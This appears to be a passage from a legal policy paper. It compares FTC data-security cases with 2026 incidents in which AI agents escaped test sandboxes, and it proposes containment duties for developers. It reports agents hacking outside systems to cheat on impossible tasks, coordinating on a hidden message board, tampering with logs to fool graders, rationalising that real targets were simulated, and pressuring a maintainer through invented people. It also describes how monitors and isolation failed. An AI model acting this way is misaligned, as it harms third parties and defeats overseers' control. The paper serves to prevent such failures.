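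The FTC alleged that Illuminate had stored student data in plain text, had not removed inactive accounts, and had not set up its logging tools to flag suspicious activity. It had no adequate incident response plan until at least November 2022. It also kept data far too long, so the intruder got records from a New York school district that had been a customer about a decade earlier and from an Illinois district that had never put the product into use. Illuminate's own procedure required it to notify those affected within 72 hours, but it did not identify about 387,000 of the students until October 2023.

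The FTC based its claim of injury on the risk of fraud and identity theft and the time parents would spend watching for them. It added that exposing a student's disability or special-education record could affect their chances of getting a job or a college place. It did not estimate how much money anyone had lost.

The complaint was more specific about cost than most. The FTC named five measures, including encryption, regular reviews of access permissions and working alerts, and alleged that any one of them would probably have prevented the breach or reduced its impact, but it did not explain how. A review of permissions should have caught an account that had been idle for more than three years. Encryption is less certain to have helped, because an intruder with administrator rights can sometimes obtain the decryption keys.

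The outside firm's reports made foreseeability easy to show, because the FTC did not have to argue about what the industry knew in general. The risk of creating such evidence might discourage companies from hiring assessors, since a company that ignores an assessor's findings has produced strong evidence against itself. But avoiding assessments is also risky, because 11 of the complaints in the Atlantic Council's study faulted companies for failing to test or audit their systems.

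Both the warnings and the remedies involved basic security. *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Roth Jackson, called the settlement's controls "foundational" and advised companies to treat any difficulty adopting them as a red flag. The FTC finalized the settlement in June 2026.

### Nomad and the test that never tried a wrong input

Unlike Illuminate, Nomad changed its software after a security audit, but the change introduced the flaw that ruined the company. The FTC's *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc.*, also from December 2025, concerns a company that traded as Nomad and ran a "bridge" for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. When a customer sent assets to the bridge, it locked them and issued an equal amount of substitute tokens on the other blockchain. Smart contracts, programs that run automatically when specified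 conditions are met, handled the exchange.

On June 21, 2022, Nomad updated the code of one of these contracts. The new code interacted badly with an existing entry in the contract's setup table, and the contract stopped checking properly whether messages were genuine. Anyone could now withdraw assets by sending a message that the contract had not already processed. On August 1, hackers began to do so. As word of the method spread, hundreds of nearly identical transactions drained the bridge of about $186 million within hours. Some people had taken assets to protect them and returned them, and Nomad recovered about $37.5 million, but its users still lost more than $100 million.

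The first failing on the FTC's list was inadequate testing. A unit test runs one small piece of a program with a chosen input and checks the result. According to an analysis after the attack, Nomad's unit tests mostly covered the "happy path," in which the contract accepts a valid message. Nomad had not tested whether the contract would reject certain invalid messages, although the FTC considered such messages reasonably foreseeable. A developer would make the same mistake by checking that a sandboxed agent can reach the software it needs, but not whether it can reach anything else.

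The FTC also faulted Nomad for having no adequate way to detect or stop an attack. A social media user alerted the company to the suspicious transactions, and its lead engineers at first debated whether the screenshots were fake. Nomad had not built in a "kill switch" or "circuit breakers" that could shut the bridge down immediately. To stop the attack, the manager on duty had to exchange snippets of code by chat with an engineer on a plane, and the bridge was empty by the time they succeeded.

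Nomad's staff had identified these problems beforehand. Months earlier, an engineer had told the chief executive that a previous serious flaw had reached users because of a lack of testing, and he blamed the rush to release code. A senior engineer had proposed circuit breakers. Nomad even wrote on one of its marketing pages about the "absurdity of letting $100M exit in one transaction without any circuit breakers." The FTC could therefore show that the company's leaders knew about the danger and the remedy.

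Nomad is the closest precedent for a duty that covers how developers test agents. The FTC said the case was about "software development practices" and used the same phrase in its unfairness count. Earlier cases also involved testing, and FTC technologists have cited two of them, D-Link and Tapplock, to show the importance of looking for security flaws before release. But most earlier cases were about exposed personal information, whereas Nomad's users lost money directly because a program did something its developer had not intended or checked for.

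The precedent has limits. Nomad's code was in public use when it failed, and the people who lost money were its own customers. Illusory settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025), so no court has considered whether inadequate testing was an unfair practice. The FTC also said very little about cost. It alleged that "readily available and relatively low-cost measures" could have prevented or reduced the failures, but didn't name them. Testing a contract with invalid messages probably costs little compared with a $100 million loss, but hiring more security staff, which the FTC also faulted Nomad for not doing, is a significant expense for a small company.

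### GoDaddy and the intruder nobody saw

GoDaddy, which hosts websites for about five million customers, had far more resources than Nomad. Many of the failings in the FTC's *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc* (2025) resulted from the company's inability to see what was happening on its own machines. In September 2020 GoDaddy had visibility into about 15,000 devices. When it finished its inventory, it counted about 450,000.

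GoDaddy also logged and monitored activity on those machines poorly. Its own policy required it to keep security logs for at least a year, but it kept some for only seven days and others not at all. Before 2020, staff checked the logs of one major service by hand and at irregular intervals. The system that gathered log data did not send alerts about possible attacks until the spring of 2020. GoDaddy did not use file integrity monitoring, which compares the files on a server with known good copies to detect tampering.

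A weak boundary inside the network made this worse. GoDaddy maintained the servers in its shared hosting service, where many small businesses kept their websites. In a separate service, customers managed their own servers, and GoDaddy could not ensure they installed security updates. Until at least April 2020, servers connecting the two services allowed traffic in both directions, so the security of the shared service depended partly on whether customers in the other service updated their servers.

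In October 2019 an intruder entered GoDaddy's network, probably through a customer's outdated server, and crossed into shared hosting. On the way, the intruder replaced files on 17 of the connecting servers, the kind of change that file integrity monitoring is meant to catch. GoDaddy did not notice for six months. In March 2020 an intruder, who may have been someone else, took GoDaddy's front page offline, and the company hired an outside firm to search its network. The firm found malicious files on about 45,000 servers, which had captured the login details of about 28,000 customers and 199 employees. The logs were too poor to show how the first intruder had entered.

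GoDaddy discovered two more breaches, one in November 2021 and the other in December 2022, because customers contacted it. In the second, the intruder got back in through a malicious file that GoDaddy had missed when it cleaned up in 2020.

None of the three companies learned of its breach from its own security tools. Illuminate noticed that its websites had gone down, Nomad heard from a stranger online, and GoDaddy found out from a broken front page and then from its customers. Better monitoring could have shortened the intrusions, even if it might not have prevented them. The court in *Carroll Towing* reasoned the same way about the absent bargee.

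The known injuries at GoDaddy were modest for a company of that size. Intruders captured about 1,000 payment card numbers, sent some visitors to pornographic or fraudulent pages, and forced customers to spend time resetting passwords and repairing websites. The FTC therefore also relied on likely injuries, since intruders with that much access could have infected visitors' computers or stolen their information. It pointed out that most visitors did not know GoDaddy hosted the sites they were using, so they could not have protected themselves. People harmed by an escaped agent would be similarly unable to protect themselves.

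The FTC called GoDaddy's security program "unreasonable for a company of its size and complexity." It alleged that the failings fell short "taken individually or together," whereas it accused Illuminate only of practices that were inadequate "together." If the FTC could prove the broader claim, any single failing on GoDaddy's list might be a violation. The FTC also alleged that "well-known and low-cost technologies and techniques" would have fixed the problems, but its own account leaves some doubt about the cost. In 2020 GoDaddy began installing software to track security updates, but it did not have the software running across most of its shared hosting until December 2021. Even if such tools are cheap for each server, introducing them across hundreds of thousands of servers may be expensive. GoDaddy settled without admitting fault and told TechRadar that it had already put a number of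 the required measures in place (*GoDaddy told to up security practices by FTC*).

### What a drafter can take from the complaints

In practice, the FTC's standard is a list of cheap, well-known precautions that companies skipped. Drafters can use the same approach to turn a general duty into specific failures that a regulator can prove. A rule for agent testing could name precautions such as testing whether a sandbox blocks forbidden connections, reviewing logs during a test, and having a working way to stop the test. A developer that skipped one would have to explain why it was too expensive or unlikely to help.

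The complaints give much less guidance on how much of each precaution a company needs. The FTC alleged that GoDaddy had tested each part of its shared hosting for break-ins only once since 2015, and that more frequent testing would have been more likely to find the flaws. It did not say how often would have been enough. The FTC also faulted Nomad for testing too few invalid messages, but did not say how many Nomad should have tried.

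When the FTC did use a precise limit, it often took that limit from the company's own rules or contracts. GoDaddy's policies required it to keep logs for a year and install critical updates within 30 days, and Illuminate's procedure required notifying people of a breach within 72 hours. A duty for agent testing could require each developer to set its own limits in writing before a test, such as how long an alert may go unanswered. Developers would then have a reason to set lenient limits, so someone would have to judge whether the limits were reasonable.

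Following the list does not guarantee that a company will avoid enforcement. Smyth and Bruemmer (2025), in *Inside Regulators’ View of ‘Reasonable Security’*, describe settlement terms as "unofficial policy" for other companies, but warn against treating the measures as a checklist. They recommend that companies regularly assess their risks and choose controls to address them. That advice matters even more for agent testing, where the public record is short. Website operators could learn from years of expert warnings and published attacks, but the first developer to encounter a new kind of escape may have only its own test results and perhaps an engineer's suspicion that something is wrong.

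## What went wrong in agent tests in 2026

OpenAI had a warning by late May 2026. A team there saw an agent leave messages for other agents and reach the internet when it should have been offline. More than six weeks later, agents under test broke into Hugging Face.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In May, OpenAI was training several research models, and many of the agents were supposed to work offline and separately. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note about it on the internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. That day, other agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to create files on its platform. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. According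 to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation, gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool alerted security staff the next day, and they traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' heavy traffic brought the server down on July 4. OpenAI then discovered that the server had been compromised at the administrator level, rebuilt it, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

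The next day, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three, who work for the AI risk research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and others on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents given such tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They got back onto the internet, set up a new message board, and turned to Hugging Face because it might hold answers or clues about how the scoring worked.

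On July 9, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base. On July 11 they entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. Within 13 hours they had gone from running code in one place to having administrator access to several groups of servers. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging platform. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

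Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. When the company's staff tried to analyze the attack logs with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff ran a freely downloadable model on the company's own machines.

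OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Its agents were still active inside its network, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

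On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It called the test environment "highly isolated" and said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems. The announcement did not mention the message board or the earlier warnings. On July 28, OpenAI added that agents had used accounts on four other services. It first described the message board at a security conference on August 5, according to Fortune (2026). On August 26, OpenAI published its full timeline, which included the May observations and the June alert.

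OpenAI also disclosed in August that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, had not been running on these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But it had improved those monitors with hindsight, so the version available in July might have done worse. The outside review by Wijk and colleagues concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or test its account of the missed warnings.

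### How the published figures fit together

Different accounts give the scale of the attack as about 700 agents, some 17,000 actions, or two and a half days. All three figures can be right because they measure different things.

Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Before the August review, the public believed only one or two agents had been involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face had seen only the attack itself and described it as the work of one automated system.

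The count of actions comes from Hugging Face's later *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, from July 9 to July 13. This period includes preparations before the agents entered Hugging Face's own systems, where they spent the last two and a half days. Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover from logs, so the true total may be higher. Dividing the actions by 700 would not give a meaningful average, since the logs may not cover every agent that took part.

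### Tests that were open to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three organizations in six of those runs. An outside testing firm, Irregular, provided the test environment. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online. Claude initially treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

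In the most serious case, four runs got into the same organization and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the public registry removed it. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them on July 24. The two affected organizations that it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

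A week later, Meta confirmed a similar incident, also involving Irregular. The model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, broke into an unidentified company's systems and altered its internal environment, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and said it was not a sandbox escape. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's sandboxing, real-time detection and process for authorizing tests with reduced safeguards.

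The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left its test connected to the internet because its agents needed to download tools and it wanted to see what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

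These counts suggest very different values for the probability *P*. Anthropic found a break-in in about one of every 23,500 runs, while AISI found unauthorized actions in one of every 12. But AISI had given its agents internet access and counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic's total includes many runs that probably never had a route to the internet. Results like AISI's are more useful for estimating how often a developer's agents would misbehave if they got out, although 122 runs on a single challenge are too few for a reliable rate.

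Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got onto the internet while Frontier Security, an American research firm, was testing it with free sandbox software from AISI. The incident was milder than some headlines suggested. K3 visited GitHub to look for answers and did not attack anyone, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Frontier said it had not meant to enable internet access. AISI blamed Frontier's configuration of the software, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Frontier ran the test independently of Moonshot, so a duty that covered only developers would not have applied to Frontier.

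In an earlier case, an agent at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, mined cryptocurrency without permission. Forbes reported the mining in March, according to the references in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). Alibaba's researchers had already documented it, along with an unauthorized network connection, in *Let It Flow* (2025). That paper describes their system as providing "secure, sandboxed environments."

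Nobody has published a reliable total of incidents. In late July, OpenAI found further escapes in its review that were limited in scope and apparently stayed within its own network, according to a Reuters report carried by CTech. Axios reported in September that tens of thousands of potential incidents were under review, and California alleges more than 80 losses of control. Some potential incidents may prove harmless, so the larger figure mainly indicates how much the developers still had to review.

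### Which safeguards failed

Some tests did not isolate the agents, and in OpenAI's the agents got past the isolation. Three of the incidents have enough published dates to show how long each organization took to discover and disclose them.

| Test | Isolation from the internet | Agents began acting on outside systems | Tester discovered it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July test | Defeated | July 11 (Hugging Face's servers) | July 20 | July 21 |
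| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Absent by mistake | April | July 24 | July 30 |
| AISI's test | Absent by choice | July 25 | July 28 | August 4 |

Anthropic's failure was easier to prevent than OpenAI's. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It had no adequate process for checking that the environment was sealed. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server, which a check against a list of known flaws would not have caught. OpenAI is now adding a second, independent layer of network isolation, so that one flaw should no longer be enough for an agent to escape.

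Anthropic's monitoring recorded the break-ins but did not alert anyone. The company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the run transcripts, after the tests had finished. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm about three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI acknowledged that monitoring designed for the evaluation itself could have caught the problem sooner.

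An OpenAI tool issued an alert on June 27, and the staff who investigated correctly identified the source. The failure came afterward, when they let the run continue and the information did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. That sequence will matter in deciding whether the July test was unreasonable. Unlike Illuminate, Nomad and GoDaddy, OpenAI had a warning from its own tools.

Outside specialists were surprised that the labs had not watched more closely. Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov she was "taken aback" by how long detection had taken. Security executives interviewed for Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) said agents had gone beyond their test environments before. Their account would help a regulator show that the danger was foreseeable, but they specialize in defenses against agents and have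 an interest in stressing the threat.

Irregular's configuration problem affected tests for two developers, which suggests that one contractor's mistake can spread widely in an industry with few specialist testers. Anthropic said that both it and Irregular could have prevented the incidents by checking every route to the internet beforehand, and that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. In data security, the FTC has similarly held companies responsible for overseeing their contractors.

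OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all went public within about a week of discovering what had happened, but they were slow to discover it. Anthropic took about three months. A rule requiring companies to notify victims within, say, 72 hours of discovery would not have helped the organizations that Claude broke into in April. OpenAI quickly admitted responsibility but took another five weeks to publish its full account of the warnings it had missed.

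### Misconfiguration or capability?

People who have studied these incidents disagree about the underlying cause, and some blame the way people set up the tests. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) attributed the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Anthropic initially called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Mitchell, a critic, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and argued that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incidents.

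Others think the main problem is what the agents can now do and how readily they do it. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" that showed agents working around technical controls. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that developers have multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent this behavior and still cannot. Because it has appeared at several companies, he suspects it is not a quirk of one company's training.

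Both companies' explanations somewhat serve their own interests. Anthropic's first account portrayed its models favorably, and OpenAI's emphasis on capability makes its own lapses look less avoidable.

Attributing the incidents to misconfiguration explains how Claude got onto the internet but does not fully explain what it did there. In all four runs against the first organization, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the target was real, but this did not lead it to stop. A newer research model did stop in a separate incident. AISI found that some of its tasks wrongly appeared impossible to solve within the rules, which may have encouraged agents to break the rules. But agents also broke the rules when they had the instructions they needed.

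By the end of August, Anthropic had revised its view and blamed both poor operational security and two faults in its models. The models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also reported an experiment on how such faults could arise. Researchers trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Because the simulations involved no real systems and the researchers had chosen the flawed exercises deliberately, the experiment shows a possible cause but does not prove that it was the cause in July.

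If misconfiguration was the main problem, the duty could resemble the FTC's existing standard and require basic checks, such as confirming that a test machine is offline. The burden *B* would be small and violations fairly easy to prove. If capability was the main problem, a developer would also have to plan for its sandbox to fail and take more precautions as its models improve, possibly including changes to how it trains them. That would cost more, and a regulator would find it harder to say how much was enough.

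The evidence points to both missing safeguards and failures to respond. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the Anthropic break-ins. OpenAI also needed someone to act on its alerts. AISI's experience shows how one problem can lead to the other. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledged that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

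## What a duty of reasonable containment would require at each step of a test

A duty that covered both causes of the 2026 incidents would require basic checks on the sandbox and preparation for its failure. Its general clause could read: "Anyone who runs an AI agent to train or test it must take reasonable measures to keep the agent within the limits of the test, given what the agent can do, the harm it could cause outside and the cost of the measures." The clause covers whoever runs the test, because AISI and Frontier Security had containment failures with models that other companies had built.

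By itself, the clause would be as hard to enforce as the order in the LabMD case. The draft below divides it into 13 requirements, two of which have no precedent in data security.

| Stage | Requirement | Closest FTC precedent | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Assess in writing what the agent could do outside the sandbox | Eli Lilly's duty to identify foreseeable risks | A dated assessment of the exact model version |
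| Before | Match the isolation to the assessment | GoDaddy's weak boundary between two services | Network settings, compared with the assessment |
| Before | Try to get out, and repeat the trial after changes | Nomad's failure to test invalid messages | The results, and a repeat on the spot |
| Before | Remove live credentials and unneeded access | Illuminate's forgotten access keys | An inventory of credentials within the agent's reach |
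| Before | Check outside testers' environments | Eight complaints about service providers | The contract and the developer's own trial results |
| Before | Find tasks that may be impossible, and give the agent a way to stop | None | A list of unsolved tasks and the instructions for them |
| Before | Do not count the agent's good behavior as containment | None | Whether the plan works if the agent ignores its instructions |
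| During | Monitor sequences of actions, across agents | GoDaddy's missing alerts | Whether a planted sequence sets off an alert |
| During | Send severe alerts to someone who can stop the run | Nomad's missing kill switch | Response time in an unannounced drill |
| During | Stop when a written condition occurs | Nomad's missing circuit breakers | Conditions that predate the run, and a record of each trigger |
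| After | Keep logs beyond the agent's reach, and review them | GoDaddy's seven-day logs | A second copy of the logs, and review records |
| After | Tell those affected | Illuminate's late notices | Dates of discovery and notice |
| After | Fix the cause before restarting | The malicious file GoDaddy missed in 2020 | A signed approval and a fresh trial |

### Before the test

The written assessment estimates how likely an agent is to escape and *L*, the harm it could do if it did. It should cover the conditions of the test as well as the model. OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. A model that is safe to test for an hour may need stronger isolation if it can work for days.

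Some security specialists doubt that anyone can make such an assessment. Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that nobody could have predicted what the agents did in July, so companies should control what an agent can do rather than try to predict what it will attempt. This is good advice for choosing controls, but an assessment does not have to predict the exact route of an escape. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses some legal scholars' argument that courts can ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but not that it settles how to divide the blame. After the 2026 incidents, a developer could hardly claim that nobody could foresee an agent looking for answers on other people's computers.

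The assessment should then determine how isolated the run must be. OpenAI's new rules already work this way. High-risk runs must have no direct or indirect route to the live internet, and must take place inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the agent from the real one. Network controls apply at both the sandbox and the wider cluster of machines. Other research runs can get live internet access case by case.

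A second layer of containment helps only if it still works when the first fails. Suppose each layer has a 10 percent chance of failing during a series of tests. If the failures are independent, both layers fail 1 percent of the time. If one flaw in a shared server makes both fail, the chance stays close to 10 percent. An inspector should therefore ask what the layers share, such as a server, a password or an administrator.

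Strong isolation is probably the most expensive requirement, though no developer has published what it costs. OpenAI wrote that its work after the incident took substantial engineering effort, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research." It paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026). At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of its kind was still on hold. Maintaining strong isolation would probably take less time and money than these delays suggest, because the companies were rebuilding systems they could have designed differently at the start.

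The developer would next have to test the isolation by trying to break it. A tester would attempt connections that the sandbox should block, including indirect ones through any service the agent can use. Anthropic has acknowledged that such checks would have helped in its own tests. A basic check takes few resources, and an inspector can repeat it in person, so this is one of the easiest requirements to enforce.

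One successful trial is not enough, because test environments change often. OpenAI notes that gaps can open through human error or through seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. It is developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research systems. These attacks take more resources than a connection check but are more likely to find unknown flaws. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, so a passed trial should count as evidence of care, not as proof that the sandbox is secure.

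Removing live credentials, meaning working passwords and digital keys, limits the damage if the sandbox fails. OpenAI had given many research runs the same credentials for its package server. Agents used them to build the first message board and later to obtain administrator access. The FTC's orders against Amazon Ring and CafePress required "least privilege," under which employees and contractors get only the access their jobs require. The same principle can apply to agents, and Borah recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. This precaution seems to require little work, since OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new runs within two days of discovering the compromise. But it cannot protect outsiders who have left their own keys exposed online, as some Hugging Face users had.

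Developers also need to check the work of outside testing firms. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, one more than it had first reported. All four occurred in tests built by the same firm. A contract should specify who verifies that a test is offline, and the developer should confirm this with its own trial instead of accepting the firm's word.

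The check should also cover the fictional details of a test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the made-up target company had the same name as a real website. In another, a fictional company's instructions mentioned a software package that did not exist, so Claude published one under that name on the public registry. Searching for such names beforehand takes little time and would protect people who don't know about the test.

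### During the test

Borah's reason for monitoring sequences of actions is that steps that are ordinary on their own may together be the start of a break-in. For example, an agent might install a package, look up a credential and then send a request to an outside server. Monitoring also has to combine records from different agents, since one agent may find a password and another may use it.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It says it is devoting significantly more computing power to this monitoring but gives no figure. An inspector could test any developer's monitors by planting a harmless imitation of an escape in a run and checking whether it sets off an alert.

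Borah argues that monitoring alone is too weak and that companies also need checkpoints, which inspect a proposed action before it happens and can block it. A preliminary experiment by OpenAI supports this. The company applied its automatic review system to a set of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The experiment was done with hindsight, but it suggests that a tool OpenAI already had could have interrupted the attack.

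Some safeguards would spoil the measurement, such as the product filters that OpenAI turned off for ExploitGym. But a checkpoint at the edge of the sandbox can block connections to strangers' computers without stopping the agent from attacking its assigned target. The duty could require a developer to explain in writing why each safeguard it turns off would interfere with the test.

An alert is useful only if someone can act on it. The law firm Thompson Coburn's *When an AI Agent Broke Out of Its Test* (2026) recommends deciding, before an agent starts, who is responsible for its limits, monitoring it, responding to warnings and stopping it. The firm notes that Hugging Face has changed its system so that severe alerts reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

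A drafter could borrow OpenAI's time limits. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A severe problem could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the July attack, which took hours to spread, but it may be too slow for later models. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a run automatically if nobody answers.

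Staff must be available around the clock, and false alarms take up their time. If a developer runs 20,000 agents and its monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for 0.1 percent of them, staff will spend ten hours investigating the 20 false alerts at 30 minutes each. The paused runs may also have to start again. A developer might make the monitor less sensitive to avoid this, so an inspector should check what the monitor misses as well as how quickly staff respond.

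Written stopping conditions reduce the pressure on the person on duty. The staff who investigated OpenAI's June alert had to decide for themselves whether the run should continue. A written rule could require a stop whenever an agent contacts a system outside the test, gains administrator control of a supporting service, or communicates with agents that should be working separately. It should also require a stop if monitoring fails.

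The conditions for stopping a test must specify how much testing to stop. If agents have been sharing information, ending one run may leave the others with everything it discovered. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every run of a particular evaluation or type of agent. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw signs of internet access in the transcripts, before it had confirmed any of the incidents. This shows that a company can accept the disruption of a broad stop on incomplete evidence.

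### After the test

Developers have to store logs where an agent cannot alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the July test tried to tamper with logs to help trick the scoring system into accepting their cheating. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used. Yao considers the log the main evidence for deciding where an agent departed from what it was authorized to do, and includes logging in a proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard. A separate copy would let an inspector check whether the log is complete.

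Anthropic's wider search suggests that a developer can review every log instead of a sample. The first stage scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. But because the first stage looked only for signs of internet access, it could have missed other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic also used its own model to review its own models, so an outside check of a sample would be worthwhile.

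Developers would have to keep logs for longer than a failure might go unnoticed. Anthropic discovered its April incidents in July, so a rule that let developers delete logs after 30 days would have allowed it to delete the evidence before then. One year, the period in GoDaddy's policy, would be a reasonable starting point.

The duty to tell those affected should begin when the tester has good evidence that an agent reached someone else's system. Anthropic sent notices to Irregular and the affected organizations three days after it identified its first three incidents, although it had trouble reaching one of them. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it linked the intrusion to its agents. Both examples suggest that a 72-hour limit is realistic. The tester should also notify services through which others may have been harmed, as Anthropic did when it alerted the registry where Claude had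 published its malicious package.

Before restarting, the tester should fix the cause, repeat the isolation trial and remove anything the agents left behind, because other agents can use it. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier attack in a shared storage area and used them to regain administrator access. Someone outside the test team should approve the restart, since the team is likely to be under pressure to finish. Anthropic added a similar control when it moved staff to security work, requiring each reassigned team to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

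The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents escaped tests, acted against users' intentions or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and analyze the training data. That would help show whether a failure began in the test environment or in training. But it would also give outsiders access to a company's most sensitive systems, so a drafter should probably require it only for incidents that reach other people's computers.

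### Two requirements that data security never needed

Data-security law has no equivalent of an impossible task that can lead software to break the rules. In the July test, tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing all such tasks would make a test less useful, because the hardest ones show when a new model has surpassed its predecessors. OpenAI also says it is difficult to ensure that every exercise in its large training runs can be solved as intended. A more practical requirement is to identify the unsolved tasks, monitor them more closely and give the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification in these situations.

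The other new problem is that an agent may behave differently if it concludes that people are watching or that its surroundings are not real. Ordinary software does not do this unless someone programs it to. Claude Mythos 5 recognized that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. Some of OpenAI's agents read about ExploitGym's scoring online and kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version did not use.

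An agent that behaves well in a drill may behave badly in a test it interprets differently. The duty should require containment to work even if the agent ignores every instruction. An inspector can check this by crossing out every measure in the containment plan that depends on the agent's cooperation.

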